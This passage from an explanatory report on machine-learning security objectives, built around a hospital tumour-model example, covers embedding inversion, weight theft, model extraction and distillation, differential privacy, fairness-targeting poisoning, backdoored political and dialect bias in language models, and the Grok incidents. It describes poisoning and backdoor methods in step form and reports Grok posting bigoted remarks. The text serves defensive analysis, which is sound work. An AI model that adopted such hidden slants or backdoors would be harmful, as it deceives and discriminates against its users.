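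Hiding which model made the embeddings is a weak defence. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one without any matching pairs to learn from. They could then infer information about the documents, such as the topic of an email. The translation was much less reliable on medical records than on the kind of text it was trained on. Between 1 and 100 per cent of the translated records were closest to the correct target, depending on the two models.

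Another common defence is to add random noise to each embedding. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount reduced search quality by only 2 per cent but cut their reconstruction score to 13 per cent of its original level. However, their attack did not try to remove the noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, first trained a program to clean the embeddings, using only noisy examples, and raised the reconstruction score by about 154 per cent over the older attack. Applied to the 13 per cent figure, that gain would bring the score back to roughly a third of its original level, but the two studies differ too much for this to be more than a rough guide.

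The numbers inside a language model, called its internal representations, can be even more revealing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different inputs lead to different representations, and presented a method that recovers the exact input from them. A company that saves these representations to speed up later answers is therefore, in effect, saving its customers' messages.

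The hospital should therefore give a feature vector the same access rules and deletion date as its source. If a patient asks the hospital to erase a report, the hospital must also erase the report's embedding. The need is even clearer for a vector of a scan's pixel brightnesses, because that vector is the scan itself in numerical form.

### Theft of the weight file

The parameters of a trained model are also called its weights. Someone who steals the weight file has an exact copy of the model and can run it without any limits or monitoring.

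Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, wrote the standard reference on preventing this, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in the report. The report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
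|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

Setting a security level such as SL3 is a good way to write a confidentiality objective for weights, because the level already specifies the attacker. It also avoids measuring leakage directly, which would make little sense when a thief usually has either the whole file or none of it. A hospital might reasonably choose SL2 or SL3, since a foreign state is unlikely to make its tumour model a top priority.

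The size of a model's weight file can help the defender. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the server, a thief needs at least two weeks to copy it over the network, which gives the owner time to notice.

Training methods are harder to protect because a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to training methods and identifies 44 kinds of attack. The five objectives do not cover training methods, so a company whose main advantage is its method would have to add an objective for it.

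### Copying a model through queries

Model extraction requires no access to the weights file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it picks the next token. It calculates these scores by multiplying a fairly short internal list of numbers by a large table of parameters. A tiny model with three tokens and only one internal number might produce the scores (2, 4, 6) for one query and (5, 10, 15) for another. Both are multiples of (1, 2, 3), so an attacker who sees both has found the last layer, apart from its scale, and knows that there is only one internal number. Real models have thousands of internal numbers and need thousands of queries, but the algebra is similar. The researchers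 found that ada has 1,024 internal numbers and babbage has 2,048.

The attack does not reach the earlier layers, which hold most of the parameters. It also requires detailed information about the scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

Instead of stealing a model's parameters, a competitor may distil the model, which means training another model on its answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign.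 Anthropic instead looked for near-identical prompts arriving from many accounts at once.

Later reports describe larger campaigns. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, with GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

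The details of these reports deserve some caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its post describes evidence such as shared payment methods and network addresses without publishing it. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, who sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. He also points out that distillation is common throughout the industry, which is true but does not answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

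Counting exchanges also measures the size of the attempt, not the leakage. To measure leakage, an owner could train a small model on a sample of its own model's answers and see how much the small model improves.

Distillation exposes a gap in the objective "protect the confidentiality of the trained model", because a competitor can use it to copy much of what a model can do without learning any of its parameters. If the owner wants to prevent this, the objective should cover the model's abilities as well as its weights. The agencies recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns, which intrudes on customers' privacy, and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. The second measure would also give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake.

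### Differential privacy

Membership inference tests cover only the attacks that the tester tries, whereas differential privacy limits all membership inference attacks, including those nobody has invented yet. Papernot (2018) points out in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that such guarantees hold whatever the attacker knows.

Let M be a training process that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

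Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The output here is the trained model, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal, which is essentially Mauri and Damiani's test for confidential training data. A training process that passed this test would learn nothing from the data, because someone could swap every record, one at a time, without changing the result.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let D contain the neighbour's scan, and let D′ contain another scan in its place. Whatever method the attacker uses, some possible models lead to the answer "yes, the scan was there" and the rest lead to "no". Let S be the set of models that lead to "yes". The true-positive rate is the chance of a "yes" when the scan was there, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The false-positive rate is the chance of a "yes" when it was not, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Therefore:

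true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

Suppose the hospital wants to limit an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent to a true-positive rate of 2 per cent. It needs e^ε × 1% ≤ 2%, so e^ε can be at most 2 and ε at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

A simple survey has exactly this level of privacy. Each patient answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. A "yes" is then twice as likely from someone whose true answer is "yes" as from someone whose true answer is "no". Nobody can be sure of any one patient's true answer, but the hospital can still estimate the share of patients whose true answer is "yes", because it knows the probability of a false answer.

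The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.69 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

For the last row, e⁵ × 1% is about 148 per cent, which sets no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The 99.3 per cent comes from applying the definition to the "no" answers instead, which gives a true-positive rate of at most 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate). A company that advertises differential privacy with an ε of 5 therefore promises very little protection against this attack, although real attacks may fall far short of the limit.

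An auditor can use the same formula to check a claimed ε. Banaei and colleagues identified 31.4 per cent of documents at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Leaving aside sampling error, any claim of an ε below ln 31.4, or about 3.4, would be false for that training run.

To train a neural network this way, engineers usually limit how much each record can change the parameters in one step and add random noise. The guarantee for this method normally includes a small term, δ, which adds to the highest possible true-positive rate. The noise reduces accuracy, often most for small groups of patients.

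The hospital also has to decide what counts as one record. If ε is 0.69 for each scan and a patient has five scans, the limits multiply, and the factor of 2 becomes 2⁵, or 32. The attacker's true-positive rate could then be as high as 32 per cent. Retraining has a similar effect. Twelve monthly models, each with an ε of 0.69 and trained on the same patient's data, have a combined ε of about 8.3, which gives almost no protection. To stay within 0.69 for the year, the hospital could allow each month only about 0.058. A usable objective would be:

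*Over one year, the models we release must together satisfy differential privacy with ε of at most 0.69 for each patient, counting all of that patient's scans.*

This covers only what people can learn from the trained models. It does not protect the scan archive or the embeddings in a search database, and it does not hide general facts. If the model shows that smokers have more tumours, people can draw conclusions about a smoker whose scan was never in the data.

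### When the weights are public

Developers can choose whether to keep a trained model confidential, and many publish the weights. Papernot argues that publishing harms security less than it appears to, because an insider may leak a secret model anyway and outsiders can train a substitute from its outputs. The owner mainly gives up a commercial advantage and control over how people use the model.

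The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2's training data along with the model, so anyone can look up what the model was trained on. A hospital that publishes a model's weights still has to keep its training data confidential, because publishing the weights does not mean that its patients have agreed to have their scans published.

Publishing the weights makes this harder because the hospital can no longer limit queries or filter answers. An attacker can also read the exact probability of every token, which membership inference often relies on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes how researchers rebuilt a heavily memorised book from an openly released Llama model, starting with a single prompt taken from the book.

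The hospital also cannot recall copies people have downloaded. It should test for membership inference and extraction before release, assuming the attacker has the full weights. If it wants differential privacy, it has to choose ε before training, because it cannot add the guarantee to a model that strangers already have.

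## Why count preventing bias as a security objective?

Xiong and colleagues list "prevent biased model" as an objective without arguing for it. They don't define bias, and their definition of robustness, resistance to malicious attacks on integrity, availability and confidentiality, doesn't cover it. They come closest to giving a reason when they say the objectives protect every asset they identified, including the ML system itself. One guess is that they thought of a biased model as a damaged system.

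Bias here means systematic error or disadvantage that falls on some groups or viewpoints more than on others. A tumour model that misses more cancers in women than in men is biased, and so is a chatbot that disparages one politician whenever someone asks about them. The best argument for making its prevention a security objective is that attackers can cause both kinds of bias on purpose. The argument is weaker for unintended bias, which is much more common.

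### Two ways to measure bias

A model satisfies demographic parity if it gives a positive answer to the same share of each group. It satisfies equalised odds if its error rates are the same in each group, both for people whose true answer is "yes" and for people whose true answer is "no". Suppose the hospital tests its model on 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People with tumours | 20 | 10 |
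| People with tumours whom the model flags | 18 (90%) | 6 (60%) |
| Healthy people | 80 | 90 |
| Healthy people whom the model flags | 8 (10%) | 9 (10%) |
| Everyone the model flags | 26 (26%) | 15 (15%) |

Demographic parity compares the two groups' figures in the last row. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, express it as a ratio, dividing the disadvantaged group's share by the other group's. Here the ratio is 15/26, or 0.58. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of unfair treatment. The rule makes some sense for hiring, but it is a bad test of a diagnosis. A perfect model would flag 20 men and 10 women, and its ratio would be even lower, at 0.5.

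Equalised odds suits the hospital better. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, measure how far a model is from it with the fairness gap:

gap = max over y of | Pr(wrong answer | group 0, true answer y) − Pr(wrong answer | group 1, true answer y) |

The model is wrong about 10 per cent of the men with tumours and 40 per cent of the women with tumours, a difference of 0.30. It is wrong about 10 per cent of the healthy people in each group, a difference of zero. The gap is the larger of these two differences, 0.30.

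Solans and colleagues use an average instead of a maximum:

average odds difference = ½ [(FPR of men − FPR of women) + (TPR of men − TPR of women)]

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The result here is ½ (0 + 0.30) = 0.15. The average can hide a problem because its two parts can cancel. If the model found 20 percentage points more of the men's tumours but had a false-alarm rate 20 points higher for women, the average odds difference would be zero. An objective should therefore use the maximum.

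### Poisoning that targets fairness

Until about 2020, research on poisoning mostly measured the damage to accuracy. Three papers from that year showed that an attacker could target a model's fairness instead. The papers used small tables of personal records and simple models, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but a team could still overlook the problems they identified.

Solans and colleagues built poisoned records one at a time:

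1. Pick a training record at random and flip its label.
2. Train a model with the record included, and measure how much it disadvantages the target group on separate data.
3. Change the record's features a little in the direction that increases the disadvantage most, without leaving the range of values found in real records.
4. Repeat until the disadvantage stops growing.

They tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which records whether police rearrested each person within two years. The attack made the model less fair and had a smaller effect on its accuracy. It also worked when the attacker had no access to the real model and practised on a substitute. In that case, accuracy became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20 per cent, which a defender could easily notice. The attack had less effect on decision trees and random forests than on the other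 models they tested.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed loan decisions. In the hospital example, an attacker using one of their methods, the anchoring attack, picks a woman's scan that shows a tumour and adds near-copies of it to the training data, also recorded as women's scans but labelled "no tumour". For men, the attacker does the reverse. The model becomes more likely to predict "no tumour" for women and less likely to do so for men.

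Mehrabi and colleagues tested their attacks on COMPAS and on datasets about credit and drug use. An existing attack designed to damage accuracy did so very well but had little effect on fairness, and Solans and colleagues found much the same. A team therefore can't assume that tests against accuracy attacks cover fairness attacks. Mehrabi and colleagues also restricted their poisoned records to ones that an anomaly detector would accept. They left open whether existing defences against accuracy attacks also protect fairness.

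Chang and colleagues attacked models trained with a fairness constraint, a rule that keeps the gap between groups on the training data below a set limit. Their attacker added genuine records equal to 10 per cent of the clean data, and could choose which records to add but not alter any features or labels. The table shows the average gap between Black and white defendants on clean COMPAS test data, under the sampling attack that harmed each model most.

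| Limit on the gap in the training data | Test gap without an attack | Test gap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The fairness constraint worked when there was no attack, but under attack, the models with a constraint became less fair than the model without one. To satisfy the constraint, the training algorithm gives extra weight to the smaller group. The attacker exploited this by adding unusual records to the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. The model without a constraint got those records wrong, but they had little effect on it.

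Chang and colleagues removed the records that were hardest to classify from the clean data and the test data, and made those records available to the attacker. This probably made the attack look stronger than it would be on untouched data.

Later theory partly supports their suspicion of a fundamental trade-off between fairness and robustness. According to *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*, a small amount of malicious noise can do only limited damage to the accuracy of the best unconstrained classifier, but this guarantee fails under a fairness constraint. The guarantee returns if the classifier may decide some cases partly at random. However, a hospital would struggle to explain to a patient that her diagnosis depended partly on chance.

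A fairness score measured on the training data is nearly useless if an attacker could have influenced that data, so the hospital needs test scans from a source it trusts.

### Slanted language models

A language model can be biased in what it writes about a subject or in how it treats a group of users. Recent experiments have produced both kinds of bias.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assume that the attacker is the company or person who builds the model and wants to sway its users. This attacker can poison any share of the training data. The most effective method they tested works like this:

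1. Collect ordinary questions about a topic, such as a politician.
2. Add a hidden instruction to each question, such as "describe this politician negatively", and have a capable model write the answers.
3. Delete the instruction, and train the target model on the original questions with the slanted answers.

Any question about the topic then acts as the trigger. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI as the topics. Another language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The untouched model scored 0.13. With 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data poisoned, one version of the attack raised the score to between 0.52 and 0.53 on all three topics. Poisoning a larger share did not make that version stronger.

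Trying to make Llama 2 more positive had little effect. The best score was 0.10, probably because the model was already so positive. An attacker may therefore find it harder to make a model praise a company than smear it, although the result might differ for a model that is less positive to begin with.

As with the backdoors described earlier, the poisoning barely changed general ability. Most of the poisoned models scored within 0.05 of the original's 0.46 on a standard exam for language models. Das and colleagues also tried two defences. Both reduced the slant, but they either made the model substantially less able or needed a lot of extra computing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it would be useful to repeat the work on a current model.

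In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger. They wrote prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired them with toxic answers based on ten racial stereotypes, and mixed the pairs into an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. They then gave two small Llama 3.2 models the same prompts in that dialect and in standard American English. When about 1 per cent of the data was poisoned (roughly 40 of 4,000 examples), the smaller model's answers to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to standard English changed much less.

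The effect was stronger in the larger model, but two models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, are too few to establish a trend. An automatic classifier measured the toxicity. Such classifiers sometimes rate harmless text in this dialect as toxic, which could have inflated the scores if the models replied in the dialect. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because when GPT-4o checked the answers for the ten stereotypes, it also found harmful patterns mostly in answers to dialect prompts.

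A backdoor's trigger can also be a whole language. *BadLingual* (2025) describes a backdoor that produces discriminatory output for speakers of a chosen language. In tests across 15 languages and two discrimination tasks, poisoning 5 per cent of the data gave a success rate above 90 per cent in most cases.

These attacks are hard to find by searching for strange trigger words, because the trigger is the way some people normally write. A tester who tries the model only in standard English would miss them. Testing in the users' own dialects and languages is a fairness practice that is also a good defence against this kind of backdoor.

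### Grok and the Pravda network

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives with each question. The change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

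If xAI's account is right, this was a security incident that caused bias without anyone touching the training data or the parameters. A team that read the first three objectives as about files would have found nothing wrong, and only "prevent biased model" would clearly have covered the incident.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed its own update rather than an intruder or a rogue employee, but the harm to readers was at least as bad. An objective that forbade only unauthorised changes would have covered the May incident but not this one.

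The Pravda network is a more disputed case. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and attract few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately flooding the web with material for chatbots to pick up.

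Researchers in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review disputed this explanation later in 2025. They tested four chatbots and found that only about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation, while about 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that a claim was doubtful. The references mostly appeared when users asked about claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers called this lack of coverage a data void, in which a chatbot searching the web finds the Pravda site because there is little else to find.

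The two rates are not directly comparable because NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread and worded some of its prompts to elicit the false answer. The data void more convincingly explains what the chatbots did, but the network's owners may still be trying to influence chatbots and succeeding only where there are no competing sources.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If seeding is the main problem, a company can block the network's sites. If data voids are the main problem, another unreliable site will fill the gap, so the chatbot also needs to detect when its sources are poor. An objective that describes the outcome, such as "the chatbot does not present a state's false claims as fact", covers both cases.

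### Weak groups and shared controls

Bias can help an attacker even if no attacker caused it. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) introduces the term "robustness bias" for cases where small changes to the input can fool a model more easily for some groups than for others. It estimates this bias from how far each person's data lies from the model's decision boundary.

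The earlier evasion example shows how this can happen. An attacker who changed each pixel by 0.01 could lower the margin on any scan by 1. Suppose the hospital's model finds the tumours in ten men and ten women. All the men's margins are above 1, but six of the women's are between 0 and 1. The ordinary test shows no gap in miss rates. Under attack, the model still finds all ten of the men's tumours but misses six of the women's, so the miss rates differ by 0.6.

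The same reasoning applies to groups unrelated to discrimination. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) investigates why poisoning works better against some parts of the data than others, and its motivating examples include malware detection and spam filtering. If a malware detector is weak on one family of programs, the writers of that family have an advantage, and the detector's owner would want to know about the weakness whether or not anyone called it bias.

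Many of the controls are also the same. If one clinic's labels miss tumours in women, the provenance records described earlier let the hospital remove those scans without first finding out whether a malicious clerk or a badly trained doctor caused the errors. Solans and colleagues point out that their attack can also model the worst harm that honest labelling mistakes could do. They mention that other researchers have used the same technique to make a model fairer, by adding "antidote" records to the training data.

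The overlap has limits, because a record of where each scan came from contains no information about patients who were never scanned. Chang and colleagues cite the example of a lender whose data shows repayment only for people who received loans. A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on that data and still be unfair when applied to all applicants. Signatures and hashes don't help with this problem, and the lender needs someone who understands how it selected its customers.

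### Objections and replies

The best objection to counting bias prevention as a security objective is that most bias has no attacker, so attack trees and attacker profiles are of little use against it. Most bias comes from past discrimination, missing data and careless labels, and Solans and colleagues agree that people often compromise fairness unintentionally. The usual reply is that threats can be accidental too, as the 1999 definition quoted earlier allows, and that a missed tumour harms the patient whether or not anyone intended it. The team also often has to act before it knows the cause. This reply justifies including bias prevention among the security objectives, but it doesn't show that security methods are enough to deal with bias.

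Another objection is that NIST's taxonomy of attacks leaves out flaws that arise without an adversary. This matters less than it might seem, because Vassilev and colleagues were classifying attacks, not advising a hospital on what to protect. An attack that makes a model unfair would still count as an integrity violation. NIST covers bias that no attack caused in its general framework for AI risks, where "fair" and "secure" are separate qualities of a trustworthy system.

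Some researchers prefer to separate fairness from security. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) divides trustworthiness into fairness, explainability, auditability, and safety and security. It places the detection and prevention of discrimination under fairness, and protection from accidents and attackers under safety and security. Separating the two need not mean neglecting fairness, which all but two of the 32 policy frameworks in the paper's survey mention. A company with a competent fairness team could reasonably make the same separation. The danger is that both teams miss a case of deliberate bias, because the fairness team assumes nobody has tampered with the data and the security team monitors only accuracy.

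Fairness measures can conflict, so it may be impossible to achieve "prevent biased model" by every measure at once. Suppose the hospital improves its model until, in both groups, it finds 90 per cent of the tumours and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy patients. The model now satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it flags 26 of the 100 men and only 18 of the 100 women, so it fails demographic parity. To flag 26 women, it would have to raise false alarms about eight more healthy women.

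A flagged man is also more likely to have a tumour than a flagged woman. Of the 26 men flagged, 18 have tumours (69 per cent), compared with nine of the 18 women flagged (50 per cent). This is an example of a more general problem. Chang and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and co-authors that when a condition is more common in one group, a model can't in general have equal false-positive rates, equal false-negative rates and equally reliable risk scores in both groups.

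The hospital can deal with this by choosing one measure and giving its reasons. It may have fewer distinct options than the number of definitions suggests. Solans and colleagues cite research that found fairness measures fall into three clusters, and measures within a cluster tend to be correlated.

Finally, many security staff probably don't know enough about discrimination to do this work, and the interviews described earlier suggest that testers from security firms mostly look for security flaws. But fairness specialists may know just as little about attackers. The fairness constraint in Chang and colleagues' experiment was standard good practice, and the attacker was able to exploit it. It makes sense to split the work. Doctors and fairness specialists can choose the measure and the limit, and security staff can protect the data and test the model under attack.

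### What the EU, the UK and the US do

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, deals with both bias and attacks, but in separate paragraphs. High-risk systems include many medical devices. One paragraph requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The next requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and names data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion.

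A feedback loop can make bias worse without an attacker. Suppose a hospital's model misses 20 of 100 tumours in women, the doctors trust it, and those 20 scans go into the next training set labelled "no tumour". The next model learns from data in which a fifth of the women's tumours are mislabelled, and will probably miss more of them. The same loop would also worsen the damage if a clerk had poisoned the labels.

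These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyber attacks, fraud and help with making weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The decision sets only one institute's priorities, and British equality law still applies to a biased model. But it leaves open who would investigate if a foreign state deliberately slanted a chatbot, which would involve both bias and security.

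The United States has come close to treating that kind of slant as a security matter. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested how easily attackers could hijack or misuse the models, and it also measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so about four times as often as the American models in the comparison.

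The evaluation did not depend on an outside attacker. If a developer builds a government's views into a model, the developer is the source of the bias. Das and colleagues studied this situation, so testing for it is reasonable. But the evaluation tested for only one state's narratives, so it can't show whether the American models were neutral in general.

American policy has shifted its focus to political bias. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for AI risks. An executive order issued the same day required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". "Bias" in an American security document may therefore mean political slant, while in the EU's AI Act it also covers discrimination against groups. A team that works in both places should write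 down which kind it means.

### A version the hospital can test

The hospital could replace "prevent biased model" with this:

*On test scans from sources we have checked ourselves, the shares of tumours that the model misses in women and in men must differ by less than 5 percentage points. The same limit applies to false alarms. Both limits must also hold when an attacker who knows the parameters may change each pixel by up to 0.01.*

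The wording does not specify a cause of bias, so it covers both poisoned labels and a shortage of women's scans. The 5-point figure is illustrative. The hospital would also need to limit the miss rate itself, because a model that missed half the tumours in both groups would otherwise pass.

The test needs more scans than an ordinary accuracy test because it compares two uncertain rates. Suppose the model misses 13 per cent of tumours in women and 10 per cent in men, a difference of 3 points. With 400 tumour scans from each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. The true difference could be as high as 7.4 points, so the hospital couldn't conclude that the model had passed. With 4,000 scans from each group, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, and the upper end of the range falls to 4.4 points, which is within the limit.

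Few hospitals have 4,000 tumour scans from each group to set aside for testing. A hospital that pools scans with others should protect the shared test set as carefully as its training data, because anyone who can remove the difficult scans of women from the test set can make a biased model pass.

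## Why count preventing misuse as a security objective?

Xiong and colleagues' last objective, "prevent system from misuse", can mean preventing outsiders from using a system without permission or preventing people with permission from using it to do harm.

Suppose the hospital gives its staff a language-model assistant for writing letters and summarising records. If a stranger logs in with a stolen password and reads those records, authorisation and confidentiality have failed, and the hospital and its patients are the victims. Now suppose a billing clerk with a valid account has the assistant write scam emails to pensioners who have never been patients. The system has helped to rob someone even though all the classical properties hold, since nobody has leaked or altered the hospital's data and the assistant is genuine and working.

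NIST's draft guidance for companies that build large general-purpose models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), calls the stranger's intrusion unauthorised access and the clerk's scam unauthorised use. Unauthorised access can also lead to harmful use, as when someone steals a model's weights. Earlier sections covered unauthorised access, so this one is mostly about people like the clerk.

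### From abuse cases to NIST's taxonomy

Software engineers were describing harmful users long before chatbots. A use case is a short account of how someone uses a system to reach a goal. John McDermott and Chris Fox adapted the idea to describe harm in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (1999). Their abuse case describes an interaction that harms the system, one of the people taking part, or anyone else with a stake in the system, so the victim doesn't have to be the system's owner.

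Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl set out a similar method in *Eliciting Security Requirements with Misuse Cases* (2005). They draw misuse cases in the same diagram as ordinary use cases, with the colours inverted, so that designers can see which functions a misuser could exploit and which new functions would help. For the hospital's assistant, the analysis might go like this:

1. A doctor uses the assistant to write to patients.
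2. A clerk uses the same function to write scam emails.
3. The hospital adds a function that lets security staff review suspicious accounts.
4. A reviewer reads patients' letters out of curiosity, so the hospital limits what reviewers can see.

The last step is a good reason to draw everything in one diagram, since a measure against one kind of misuse can create another.

Vassilev and colleagues define misuse more narrowly. Their category of misuse enablement covers only deliberate attempts to get around the owner's technical restrictions on a generative system. Such restrictions include standing instructions in the prompt and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

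The older definitions depend on harm, while this one depends on breaking the owner's rules, so an act can meet one without meeting the other. For example, a novelist who gets a chatbot to write a violent scene it is supposed to refuse gets around a restriction but hurts nobody, while a swindler who uses an unrestricted chatbot hurts someone without getting around any restriction. NIST's guidance for developers focuses on harm again, specifically deliberate misuse that endangers public safety or national security. A team should therefore write down both the harm it wants to avoid and the uses it forbids.

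Vassilev and colleagues published a new draft of the taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce text. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". The two abstracts are otherwise almost identical, so the new term probably doesn't limit the draft to systems that outperform people.

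### Why does the category cover only generative AI?

In the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues explain that a generative model trained on very broad data picks up many abilities, including some its developer doesn't want people to use. Developers add restrictions, which give attackers a new target. The hospital's tumour model only outputs a probability, so it has no forbidden answers or refusals to overcome.

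There was also a practical reason. Techniques for getting around restrictions are often much the same across models and forbidden uses, so Vassilev and colleagues could classify the techniques without deciding which uses are harmful.

Predictive models can still do harm when misused. An employer could run the tumour model on job applicants' scans and reject anyone it flags. If only a contract forbids this, the employer has broken no technical restriction, so the case falls outside NIST's category. The hospital would still want an objective against such misuse, but it would have to enforce it mostly through contracts and control over who can use the model.

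Misuse of a generative model should be counted separately from integrity violations, even though a model that violates its restrictions isn't behaving as its owner intended. An integrity attack on a generative system typically exploits a user who trusts the output. In the clerk's case, the user is the attacker and gets the output he wanted, so a team that looked only for deceived users would miss him.

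### The case for including it

Threat modelling suits misuse better than it suits most bias, because misuse involves an adversary. The team can describe the clerk's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and can ask testers to play his part.

The harm is also real. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office assessment based on industry reporting, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial generative AI services to attack many targets, and reportedly broke into several devices with stolen passwords. In a June 2026 case, an attacker had AI agents test malicious code against different security products. Both attackers used AI services as tools against other people's systems.

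A model's provider is often the only party that can act early. NIST says the original developers know the most about how a model works and what it can do. The pensioners in the hospital example can't see the clerk's requests, and they may never learn that he used an AI system.

The February attack also supports the opposing argument. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Their owners could probably have stopped the attack with ordinary precautions, whatever the AI companies did. The case justifies giving providers the objective of preventing misuse, but not relying on them alone.

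Misuse prevention also depends on the other objectives. NIST advises companies not to develop a model whose safety relies on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If one department handles misuse and another handles the weights, someone has to make sure the second knows how the first depends on it.

### Should providers police their customers?

Manufacturers don't usually secure their tools against the people who buy them. Nobody expects a pen maker to prevent customers from writing ransom notes, for example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument about AI in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), comparing a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things.

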